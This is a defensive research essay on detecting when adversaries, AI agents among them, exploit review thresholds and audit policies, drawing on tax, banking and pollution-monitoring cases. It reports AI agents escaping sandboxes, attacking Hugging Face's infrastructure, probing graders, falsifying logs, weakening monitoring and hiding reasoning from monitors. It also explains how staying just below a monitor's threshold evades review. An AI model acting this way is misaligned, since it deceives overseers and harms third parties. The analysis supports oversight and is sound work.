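Suppose the trait is committing violations below the threshold, and it earns 0.1 points more reward than other behaviour. If 1% of attempts have the trait, the covariance between the trait and reward is about 0.001. At 10% it is 0.009, so the trait spreads about nine times as fast. If no attempts have the trait, it cannot spread, however much reward it would earn. The same happened in the paper's simulations, where traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer, and a trait that no available action displayed never appeared. This is a reason for developers to look for such violations early in training, while they are rare.

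*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can raise a model's score on almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind.

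If the prediction is right, a model could apply its general habit of looking for the grader to a monitor that was not part of its training. Developers would have reason not to prevent this by narrowing the training, because they vary it to make models useful for many kinds of work. But a model with this habit would still have to learn where a particular service has set its monitor's threshold.

### Acting on a check that did not exist

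In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) described the breach as autonomous. The agents were supposed to exploit specific vulnerabilities and submit the answer strings, called flags, that they found there.

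Many of the agents went on attacking other systems after they had already obtained the flags by unauthorised means. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, trace this to the agents' mistaken belief that OpenAI's grader would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. The benchmark's published description led the agents to expect this check, and they looked for ways to defeat it. Gans and Holden draw on OpenAI's report and on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The investigators found that agents had searched for access largely to learn how the scoring worked, and that some had worked on making the record of their actions misleading.

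The agents formed beliefs about the oversight and changed their behaviour because of them, but those beliefs were wrong. The extra attacks could not earn any credit, because the grader checked only the flag. Their attempts at concealment also failed, because evidence of the main violation survived. The agents profited little, but they still harmed Hugging Face.

A defender therefore can't assume that a model with a poor understanding of the oversight policy is safe. An adversary that overestimates the checks may avoid violations, as deterrence theory suggests, or it may commit more of them to get around imagined checks. The agents also shared a message board, which can spread wrong guesses about the policy as quickly as correct ones.

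Models sometimes have better ways than guessing to find out how they are being checked. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples in some of their tests. They also cite a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Of these cases, this is the closest to a deliberate probe. It also suggests that an agent with access to code and repeated attempts may need far fewer observations than an outside user who sees only what gets blocked.

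### Whether models are becoming harder to monitor

Even a model that accurately understands its oversight must be able to act on that knowledge without attracting attention. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues draw on AISI's pre-release tests of models and conclude that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

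A monitor can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it out. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous limit among tested models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the test covered mathematics rather than misconduct, but the result suggests that models can now do more planning without writing it where a monitor could read it.

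AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. An earlier OpenAI study had found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote, even when told they were being monitored. AISI explicitly instructed its models to omit the content, so its result concerns their ability to do so. It doesn't report how often models do this in ordinary use.

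AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, scored 32%, so the trend isn't consistent from one model to the next.

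AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, who also worked on the December report, had written in a personal comment that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, and that oversight might be in an easy phase.

There is still little evidence from outside the developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that current disclosures rely largely on developers' own evaluations, and recommends a repeat audit by people with deeper access.

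### How far to trust a low miss rate

Developers often cite a monitor's miss rate, the share of test violations it fails to flag, as evidence that it works. Testers produce these violations through red-teaming, or deliberately playing the adversary. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the miss rate of one monitor formerly used at OpenAI ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how testers produced the attacks.

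Out of 1,000 violations, a monitor fails to flag 5 at a miss rate of 0.5% and 230 at a rate of 23%. A miss rate of 0.5% could come from a strong monitor or from weak attacks, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how hard the testers tried and whether the rate was still rising when they stopped. If it was, they had not found the monitor's limit. Where several kinds of attack give different results, it is safer to plan with the highest miss rate.

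Test attacks stand in for the violations a monitor would meet in deployment, but they may contain giveaways that real violations would lack. For instance, the model's reasoning might mention a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. The monitor would then score well because of a clue it wouldn't have in deployment. Griffin and colleagues argue that using a miss rate as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument for why the test attacks are informative, and they consider it an open problem how to make that argument convincing. A high miss rate calls for the same caution, because a deployed model may never produce anything like the test attacks.

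Counts of real incidents have a similar weakness. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts that one of its monitors found as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some.

An average miss rate also doesn't show which violations the monitor misses. In the example service, reviewers would catch about 79.6% of a random mix of violations if the monitor's miss rate were 0.5%, and about 61.6% if it were 23%. But an adversary that knows which violations the monitor misses would commit only those, and its chance of getting caught would be 0.08% at either miss rate. Improving the monitor can still make such violations harder to find or less worthwhile.

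### From the laboratory to real use

Much of this evidence comes from artificial scenarios, fictional documents or models without their usual safeguards. Researchers have seen much milder behavior in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. These counts miss any reasoning about oversight that the models did not write out.

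More serious evidence comes from inside OpenAI, which reported, according to ifeng, that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. In those cases the agents' written reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning. Someone reading that reasoning therefore had a good chance of noticing the attempts. That would not help much in a system where reviewers see only the actions that score above a threshold.

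None of the studies described here tested whether a deployed model can work out a threshold or an audit rate from its own experience and use it to its advantage. Experiments on bunching (an excess of cases just below a threshold) and on visible audit notices come closer, but a defender will still want to know whether the model in their own system can do this.

The two-copy design of Højmark and colleagues suggests a way to test whether an agent would learn and use the review policy. The defender runs the same agent in two isolated copies of the service that differ only in which actions go to review. The agent experiences blocks, delays and penalties for as long as it would in practice, and the defender records every violation in both copies, including those that no reviewer would normally see. If the agent's violations shift with the review rule, it has learned something about the rule and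 is using it. The defender needs about 90 independent violations from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 70% in the share that fall in one category. A well-behaved model may take a very long time to produce that many, and a finding of no shift would apply only to that model and that amount of experience.

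## Finding signs that the policy is already being exploited

A trial on isolated copies shows what an agent would do, but the operator of a running service also needs to know whether somebody is already exploiting the review policy. The operator can look for a cluster of scores just below the threshold, a change in behaviour when checks stop, and violations among the actions that the monitor let through. All three tests can find nothing while exploitation goes on, so the operator has to know what kind of adversary each one would miss.

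### A pile-up just below the threshold

An adversary that knows the threshold and can control its score has little reason to score far below it, since a more cautious violation usually achieves less. When there are many such adversaries, their scores pile up just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching. Economists use bunching to study how people respond to tax rules, and AI researchers have looked for it in language models during training.

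Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, set out a method for firms' tax reports. Applied to a monitor's scores, it has four steps:

1. Divide the scores into narrow bins and count the actions in each.
2. Set aside a window around the threshold, where avoidance may have distorted the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extend it across the window. The curve estimates what the counts would have been without avoidance.
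4. Below the threshold, add up the differences between the actual counts in the window and the curve.

If bin *j* has midpoint *y*ⱼ and contains *F*ⱼ cases, a typical curve is the polynomial

*F̂*ⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*y*ⱼ + *β*₂*y*ⱼ² + … + *β*₅*y*ⱼ⁵,

and the excess is

*B* = Σ(*F*ⱼ − *F̂*ⱼ),

where the sum covers the bins from the lower edge of the window up to the threshold.

If the window is too narrow, displaced cases pull the curve upwards and the excess looks smaller than it is. Counts otherwise fall steadily as firms get larger, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez start the window where the counts begin to rise. They then extend it above the threshold until the number of cases missing there roughly equals the excess below. This assumes that avoiders only move from above the threshold to below it. In an AI service, an adversary might add new violations below the threshold without removing any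 above it, in which case the defender would have to choose the window's upper edge some other way.

Suppose the curve for the example service predicts 1,000 actions a day in a band just below the threshold, and the log contains 1,150. The excess is 150 actions, or 15%. A count of independent events has a standard error of about its square root, here 34, so the 95% interval runs from about 84 to 216 extra actions, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the excess.

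That interval is too narrow, because the 1,000 is itself an estimate. If the curve has a standard error of 50, the combined standard error is about 60 and the interval widens to roughly 30 to 270. Actions also tend to come in runs. If each agent produces ten similar actions in a row, the 1,150 actions carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. The standard error of the count rises to about 107, and an excess of 150 would not be unusual. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate their errors by bootstrapping, which means they repeat the whole calculation on resampled data, in their case 200 times. A defender can do the same but should resample whole accounts or agents, to keep the runs together.

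### The €6 million line in Spain

In 1995 the Spanish tax authority created a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer and better qualified auditors than the rest of the authority, but firms above and below the threshold face the same tax schedule and reporting duties. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007 with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

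They found a clear excess of firms just below the threshold in every year. Their estimate implies roughly 30% more firms between €5.7 million and the threshold than the curve predicts. The average cut in reported revenue was €94,000, or about 1.6% (standard error €5,000), across all firms within reach of the threshold, including those that did not react. Firms that did react cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

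The researchers used costs to test whether these firms sold less or hid some of their sales, since the pile-up alone doesn't show which. If firms had produced less, both materials and wages should have jumped as a share of revenue at the threshold. Wages rose from about 10% to 11%, but materials fell from almost 80% to 78%. This fits firms that hid revenue, overstated their purchases and understated their wages, although the researchers caution that the pattern doesn't identify causes. A defender can similarly compare actions just below the monitor's threshold with those just above it, on features that the monitor doesn't use for its score.

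The size of a pile-up is a poor guide to the amount of misconduct. In sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, where invoices leave a trail, the average response was mostly between €110,000 and €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels it was only €60,000 to €70,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez explain that extra auditors are a greater threat where there is a trail to follow, and that restaurants may well evade more tax than metal manufacturers. Similarly, an AI service with weak reviewers could see a smooth distribution even when there is misconduct, because adversaries have little reason to avoid review if the detection probability *d* is low.

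The test also misses adversaries that stay well below the threshold. Some of the Spanish firms did so, perhaps because they couldn't report only part of a large transaction, and this spread biases the estimated response downwards. A monitor's score is harder to control than a revenue figure, so the spread could be much wider in an AI service.

It also misses small numbers of violations. Ten violations a day add 1% to a band of 1,000 daily actions, where chance alone shifts the daily count by about 3%. After 40 days the excess would reach two standard errors, but only if the curve was accurate to well within 1%, which is hard to achieve with a polynomial.

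### Innocent pile-ups and placebo thresholds

The best-known case of people staying below a limit comes from banking. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation. Customers have therefore had half a century to learn it. Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is an offence called structuring. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes network, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days. FinCEN's *SARs Lead to Structuring and Tax Convictions* describes a married couple who ran a business. One bank report on them noted over 30 cash withdrawals in 90 days, all just under $10,000.

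Banks filed more than 500,000 reports of structuring between March 2012 and March 2015 and, according to Reuters, flagged it more often than any other suspicious activity. These reports are suspicions, not confirmed cases, but they show that a well-known threshold makes avoidance common and fairly easy to spot, at least when the adversary stays close to the limit and uses one bank.

But avoiding a report is not always a sign of some other crime. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US tax authority, reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from a legal source in 91% of the 278 cases where it could determine the source. These people may still have broken the law, because structuring is illegal wherever the money comes from. But an investigator who took the pattern as proof of drug dealing or tax fraud would usually have been wrong.

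An AI service has its own innocent causes of bunching:

- A user whose harmless request gets blocked may reword it until it passes.
- A language model that assigns scores out of 100 may favour round numbers such as 90.
- Another rule may apply at a nearby value. In the Spanish data there is a smaller spike at about €4.75 million, where a requirement for an external audit can begin.

To check for such causes, the defender can repeat the calculation at placebo thresholds, which are scores where nothing changes for the person or agent being monitored. If the real threshold is 0.93, the placebos might be 20 scores between 0.60 and 0.85. If several of them also show an excess of about 15%, the curve fits badly or the scores cluster naturally, and the excess at 0.93 is weak evidence of exploitation.

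One such comparison comes from Spain, where firms below a revenue limit paid a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points lower. The government changed this limit over the years. The limit mattered to firms, so it was not a true placebo, but Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching in response to it. A general wish to look small therefore can't explain the pile-up at €6 million.

Moving the threshold is a stronger test. Bunching caused by avoidance should move with the threshold once adversaries have learned its new position, whereas bunching at round numbers will stay where it was.

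### Comparing behaviour when checks are on and off

Adversaries may leave no pile-up if they respond to the timing of checks instead of a score. The defender can then compare behaviour during checks with behaviour at other times, but needs a second measure of behaviour that works in both periods.

US air-quality monitoring is an unusually clear example. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, but many monitoring sites measure them only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. Pollution has no natural six-day cycle, so if polluters weren't avoiding the monitored days, the air should be about equally dirty on monitored and unmonitored days.

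*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements of haze around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was steady across the five days without monitoring and dipped on the sixth, when monitoring took place. Adjusting for weather, season, day of the week and location did not change the estimate.

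The average gap of 1.6% is small, but it exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard. There was almost no gap when recent air quality had been good. People were apparently cutting pollution on monitored days mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences. A defender who tests only for an average difference could miss an adversary that behaves this way, so it makes sense to look separately at the periods or tasks where the adversary would gain most from violations.

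In placebo tests, Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. The most convincing test used 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the official calendar continued. Pollution rose on the calendar's monitoring days and barely changed on other days, so the gap had come from unusually low pollution on monitored days.

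The comparison doesn't show who was responsible. Factories would find it hard to coordinate on their own, and Zou found signs that local governments were involved. Officials were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can shift production from day to day. Similarly, the AI agents to examine first are those whose tasks can be postponed.

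### When the comparison itself misleads

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution from 2014 to 2020 was about 9% higher on unmonitored days around sites that measure every third day, but the result for six-day sites was inconclusive. Zou had earlier found a clear gap at six-day sites and a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3% at three-day sites.

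The two studies cover different years and measure pollution differently. Zou used lightly processed satellite readings. The inspector general used estimates from a model that combined satellite data with weather and readings from ground monitors. Such an estimate might change near a site when that site's monitor is off, even if the air stays the same. An AI service would face a similar problem if it counted violations with the same monitor it was switching on and off.

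The inspector general also found pollution about 4% higher when sites that normally measure every day were offline. This is weaker evidence of avoidance, because those gaps don't follow a set schedule. The inspector general suggests that local agencies might schedule maintenance for days when they expect dirty air, but something that dirties the air might also take monitors offline. A defender should choose the periods without checks at random to rule out such shared causes.

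The inspector general then tested each site separately. Of 423 sites that operated intermittently, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites. If the tests used the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11 such results in the first group and 15 in the second, so it could explain most of the 22 but only a small share of the 151. The inspector general still did not conclude that anyone had acted maliciously at any particular site. It recommended regular screening to decide which sites deserve a closer look, and an AI service should probably use such results the same way.

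Some forms of avoidance produce no difference between monitored and unmonitored periods. In 2017 the state of Texas gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so the monitor detected less pollution. An adversary with live information can avoid detection by a monitor that never switches off. There is also no difference if the adversary doesn't notice that checks have stopped, or if it commits all its violations where nobody ever checks.

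To run the comparison, the example service could suspend human review of certain low-risk, reversible actions on randomly chosen days. It would keep complete logs, and reviewers would later read random samples from both kinds of day without knowing which was which. Suppose 1% of actions are violations on days with review and 2% on days without, and reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read. They then need to read about 2,900 actions from each kind of day to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 reviews a day, reading both samples takes 58 days.

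### Reading what the monitor let through

Bunching and on-off gaps are indirect signs of exploitation. A defender can also look for violations directly, by having people read actions that scored below the threshold and count the violations they find. Banks do this to check the rules that flag transactions for investigation, and call it below-threshold testing.

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the country, spent five years checking transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert, then ignored the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. From 2007, staff sampled transactions just below the resulting limits and had investigators review them. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of half the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report of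 suspicious activity. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stated in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that the tests regularly found that more than 25%, and as many as 80%, of the sampled transactions should have led to a report.

Some employees wanted to lower the limits, but the bank stopped the tests instead, in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed it was failing to address a continuing problem. The bank kept the caps because they allowed it to employ fewer investigators. At the time, it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. When the bank later reanalysed just six months of activity, it generated another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports. Its parent company agreed to pay a penalty of $528 million.

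The tests showed that the limits were far too high, but not that any customer had worked out where they were, since a badly placed threshold misses violations even if nobody is trying to avoid it. One way to tell the difference is to compare the violation rate just above and just below the threshold. If the monitor's scores are any good, the rate should fall gradually as the score falls. A higher rate just below the threshold than just above it would be hard to explain without avoidance.

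### What a clean sample rules out

If random audits find no violations at all, the defender can calculate how many might still be there. Let *v* be the share of violations among the actions below the threshold. An audit catches one with probability *v* × *d*, so the chance that *n* independent audits catch none is

(1 − *v* *d*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *v* that makes this chance equal to 5%. It is approximately

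*v* = 3/(*n* *d*).

With 100 audits and perfect reviewers, the bound is about 3%. If *d* is 0.8, the bound rises to 3.75%. The example service has 99,600 actions a day below the threshold, so a day of clean audits is still consistent with about 3,700 violations.

| Audits, all clean | Time at 100 a day | Upper bound if *d* = 0.8 | Violations a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 3.75% | About 3,700 |
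| 1,000 | 10 days | 0.375% | About 370 |
| 3,000 | 30 days | 0.125% | About 125 |
| 37,350 | About a year | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates. The true number may be zero, but the audits can't show that. They rule out widespread misconduct quickly but rare misconduct very slowly. For a service where one violation could do serious damage, even the bound in the last row may be too high.

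The bounds are only as reliable as the assumed value of *d*. If reviewers actually recognise 40% of violations, every figure in the last column doubles, and if they can't recognise a certain kind of violation, clean audits provide no evidence about how often it occurs. The defender can measure *d* by planting known violations among the audited actions, though the result applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. The calculation also assumes that agents can't predict an audit, and that the number of violations stays fairly steady, so thirty clean days in June don't rule out a burst of violations in July.

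A single catch can be a sign of many missed violations. In the example, reviewers catch one in every 1,245 violations below the threshold, so one catch in 30 days suggests about 40 violations a day. With only one catch, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 200 a day. Closing the responsible account and treating the matter as an isolated case would be a mistake.

### Sampling where the other tests point

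In the bunching example, 100 audits a day spread over everything below the threshold would take more than a week, on average, to catch one of the 150 extra actions, even if all of them were violations. Those 150 violations would make up 13% of the 1,150 actions in the band just below the threshold, so if the service moved one day's audits to that band and chose actions at random within it, the 100 audits should catch about ten.

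If those 100 audits found no violations, the upper bound at *d* = 0.8 would be 3.75% of the band, or about 43 violations a day. The service could then be confident that most of the 150 extra actions were not violations of a kind its reviewers can recognise, and an innocent cause, such as users rewording blocked requests, would be more likely. The audits would not have covered the other 98,000 or so actions below the band, where an adversary that keeps a wide margin would be, so the service should return to auditing the whole range the next day.

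## Choosing what to publish and what to keep secret

An operator that finds signs of exploitation will probably want to say less about how its reviews work. It can hide the whole rule, publish the whole rule, or publish the rule and the odds of an audit while keeping secret which cases are picked. Lawyers and economists have argued over these options for tax returns, loans and speed traps. The best choice depends largely on who would learn the rule and what they could do with it.

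### The case for hiding the rule

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses an algorithm to give each tax return a "DIF" score, which helps it decide which returns to audit. It can keep the method secret under 26 U.S.C. 6103(b)(2), under which no law requires the government to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement". TRAC, a group that collects data on federal enforcement, reproduces the provision on its website.

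Congress added this clause in 1981, during a court case over tapes of tax data. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld an order to release the tapes because the government had not shown a serious risk that anyone could identify taxpayers from them. The Supreme Court had put that order on hold when Congress changed the law. The clause also covers individual scores, according to a legal opinion in the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), so Americans cannot look up their DIF scores the way they can look up their credit scores.

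*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects the reasons that courts and officials give for this kind of secrecy. Judges have accepted that people who knew their IRS audit scores, called DIF scores, could learn to lower them and avoid an audit. A related argument is that if the IRS published its criteria, people who didn't meet them would know they could cheat safely. An FBI official similarly argued in an affidavit that discussing the capabilities of phone-tracking equipment in court would help suspects develop countermeasures.

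These arguments apply to the example service, where a violator who knows the threshold and can control the score runs about a thousandth of the risk. If the rule is secret, an outsider has to probe for it and may lose accounts doing so. Secrecy is therefore most valuable when violations are easy to disguise and probing is likely to lose accounts.

### What an adversary can do with the information

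Cofone and Strandburg accept that some disclosures help cheats, but think that officials and companies use this argument far too broadly. A decision-maker usually can't observe what it really wants to know, such as whether a borrower will repay, so it relies on stand-ins, or proxies. In a second article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases gaming:

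1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves how they look without making them any more deserving.

The last condition matters because some strategic behaviour is welcome. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower a credit score is doing what the lender wants. The third condition rules out many changes that are possible in theory. If an algorithm flags plane tickets bought with cash at the last minute, a drug smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but the smuggling business might depend on late bookings and cash.

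By this test, an AI service can safely publish a lot, including what it forbids, the penalties, and the kind of harm the monitor is supposed to prevent. Publishing the exact features that raise a score is riskier, since an adversary may be able to change them while still committing the violation.

However, the argument is weaker for oversight than for loans or jobs. Cofone and Strandburg say that when enforcement is sparse enough, people can arrange their illegal behaviour to avoid it. The example service reviews only 0.5% of its actions. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complicated algorithms to be hard to game because people would have to coordinate many changes at once. But an AI agent can try many combinations quickly, so complexity may protect a monitor less than it protects a credit score.

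### Publishing the rule and planning for the response

If people will change their behaviour in response to a published rule, its owner can choose one that still works after they do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

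In one model, the owner first publishes a classifier. Each person then changes their features if a better decision is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The owner knows how much each change takes and picks the classifier that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple numerical example. Scores run from 1 to 100, people with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. With a pass mark of 50, unqualified people on 48 and 49 would buy enough points to pass, so the rule's owner sets the mark at 52. People on 50 and 51 then buy the points they need, but people on 49 don't, because three points would cost them the full value of acceptance. The rule now sorts everyone correctly, but qualified people on 50 and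 51 have to pay to be accepted.

The owner of a monitor would lower the threshold instead. Suppose an adversary can cut a violation's score by up to 0.03 before disguising it stops being worthwhile. A threshold of 0.90 then catches everything that a threshold of 0.93 would have caught without disguises. But if 1,000 actions a day score between the two thresholds, the example service needs 1,000 more reviews a day, when its total budget is only 500. If disguising a violation has no downside for the adversary, no threshold that keeps reviews within the budget will work.

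Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it is for spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when that estimate was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. They acknowledge that some problems may still require secrecy.

### What hiding the rule costs

People who don't know a rule respond to their best guess of it, which can hurt both them and the rule's owner. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an owner who designs a rule assuming people will know it, then keeps it secret. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

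Let *E* be the group whose outcome depends on whether they know the rule or guess it. Secrecy harms the owner for each member of *E* whom the published rule would have judged correctly, and helps for each member it would have judged wrongly. The second kind can't outnumber all the published rule's mistakes. If *e* is its error rate, the price of opacity is therefore at least

P(*E*) − 2*e*,

and secrecy is certain to hurt the owner when P(*E*) > 2*e*. If a published rule would misjudge 3% of people, hiding it increases errors whenever guessing changes the outcome for more than 6%.

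Secrecy can cause errors even when people guess the rule well. People change only as much as they need to reach the boundary they believe in, so a slight underestimate leaves them all just short of the real one. In a simulation with a single feature, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points when people's guesses were nearly perfect. Ghalme and colleagues also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed an approval they would have received under a published rule.

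Everyone in *E* would be accepted under the published rule and rejected under the secret one. A monitor rejects an action by sending it to review, so secrecy sends reviewers more harmless actions but also more violations, which the defender wants reviewed. The theorem counts a missed violation and a wasted review as equally bad, although a missed violation may do far more damage. The theorem is a good argument against making honest users guess, but it doesn't show that an AI service should publish its threshold.

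Keeping a rule secret can still lead to more mistakes even if the owner changes it often. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, an owner who doesn't randomise makes many times more mistakes than with a published classifier. One of the factors in this increase is 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* measures how slowly people forget old rules. This factor is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. The problem may be smaller for a typical service. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from publishing its algorithm, even though users respond strategically.

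### Leaks and outside scrutiny

Hardt and colleagues describe secrecy as "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions it produces. A secret with a 10% chance of leaking each month has only a 28% chance of lasting a year. If the operator doesn't notice the leak, it will keep relying on protection it no longer has.

Secrecy can also hide bad decisions by the owner. In their later article, Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers may cite the risk of gaming when they really want to avoid scrutiny of a biased or careless system. The tax clause is open to this objection because the official who judges the harm also runs the agency that wants the secrecy. Outsiders need to be able to check choices like the alert limits at U.S. Bank, which suited its small team of investigators and let through many suspicious transactions.

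Outside auditors can find faults in a selection process without its details being made public. GAO did this at the IRS, which did not have to publish its scoring formula. GAO examined how the division for wage earners selects returns for audit and found that it had no established objectives for the process and had not defined "fairness and integrity". GAO's *IRS Return Selection*, a review of the division for small businesses, found unclear objectives and inconsistent documentation.

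Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing error rates first, since they consider this safe, and demanding more information if the errors look suspicious. For a monitor, an overall false-alarm rate reveals little, but a breakdown of which violations it misses would show adversaries what they could do undetected. An outside auditor should see the breakdown, but it probably should not be published.

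### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

The third option follows Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping only the random draw secret. Honest people learn the rule, outsiders can check it, and the rule can't leak because it is already public. Braverman and Garg show that publishing the odds can also make decisions more accurate.

In the paper's example, half the people have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a value of 2 and are qualified. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the owner accepts only people with a 2, everybody shows a 2 and the rule is right 50% of the time. If the owner instead promises to accept every 2 and to give each 1 a 50% chance, faking a 2 raises the chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points. That gain only equals the cost of faking, so nobody fakes, and accuracy rises to 75%.

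The promise to use a random rule is hard to keep. Once everyone shows their true value, the owner could reject all the 1s and be right every time. If people expect that, they start faking again and accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove, for one-dimensional features and a broad class of costs, that whenever a random rule beats every fixed rule, the owner is tempted to break it in this way. Random audits that find nothing create the same commitment problem.

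Measurement noise can replace the promise. If an unqualified person has a 50% chance of showing a 2 without doing anything, the owner can use a fixed rule and still reach 75% accuracy. Noise did little to slow an adversary searching for a threshold, but here it reduces the benefit of a disguise, even for someone who knows the rule.

For an AI service, the example suggests replacing a sharp threshold with a gradual rise in the chance of review. In the example service, that chance jumps from 0.1% to 100% at a single score, so even a disguise that takes a lot of effort may be worthwhile for an adversary. If the chance rose over a wide range of scores, lowering the score slightly would reduce the chance of review only slightly. The review budget limits how wide the range can be.

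An operator could also publish several possible rules and hide which one applies. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces its interviews will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so candidates have to prepare for both. In the paper's model, the best amount of ambiguity usually lies between full disclosure and full secrecy. Hiding only the threshold has a limited effect, because a cautious candidate who hears that the pass mark will be between 60 and 70 aims for 70.

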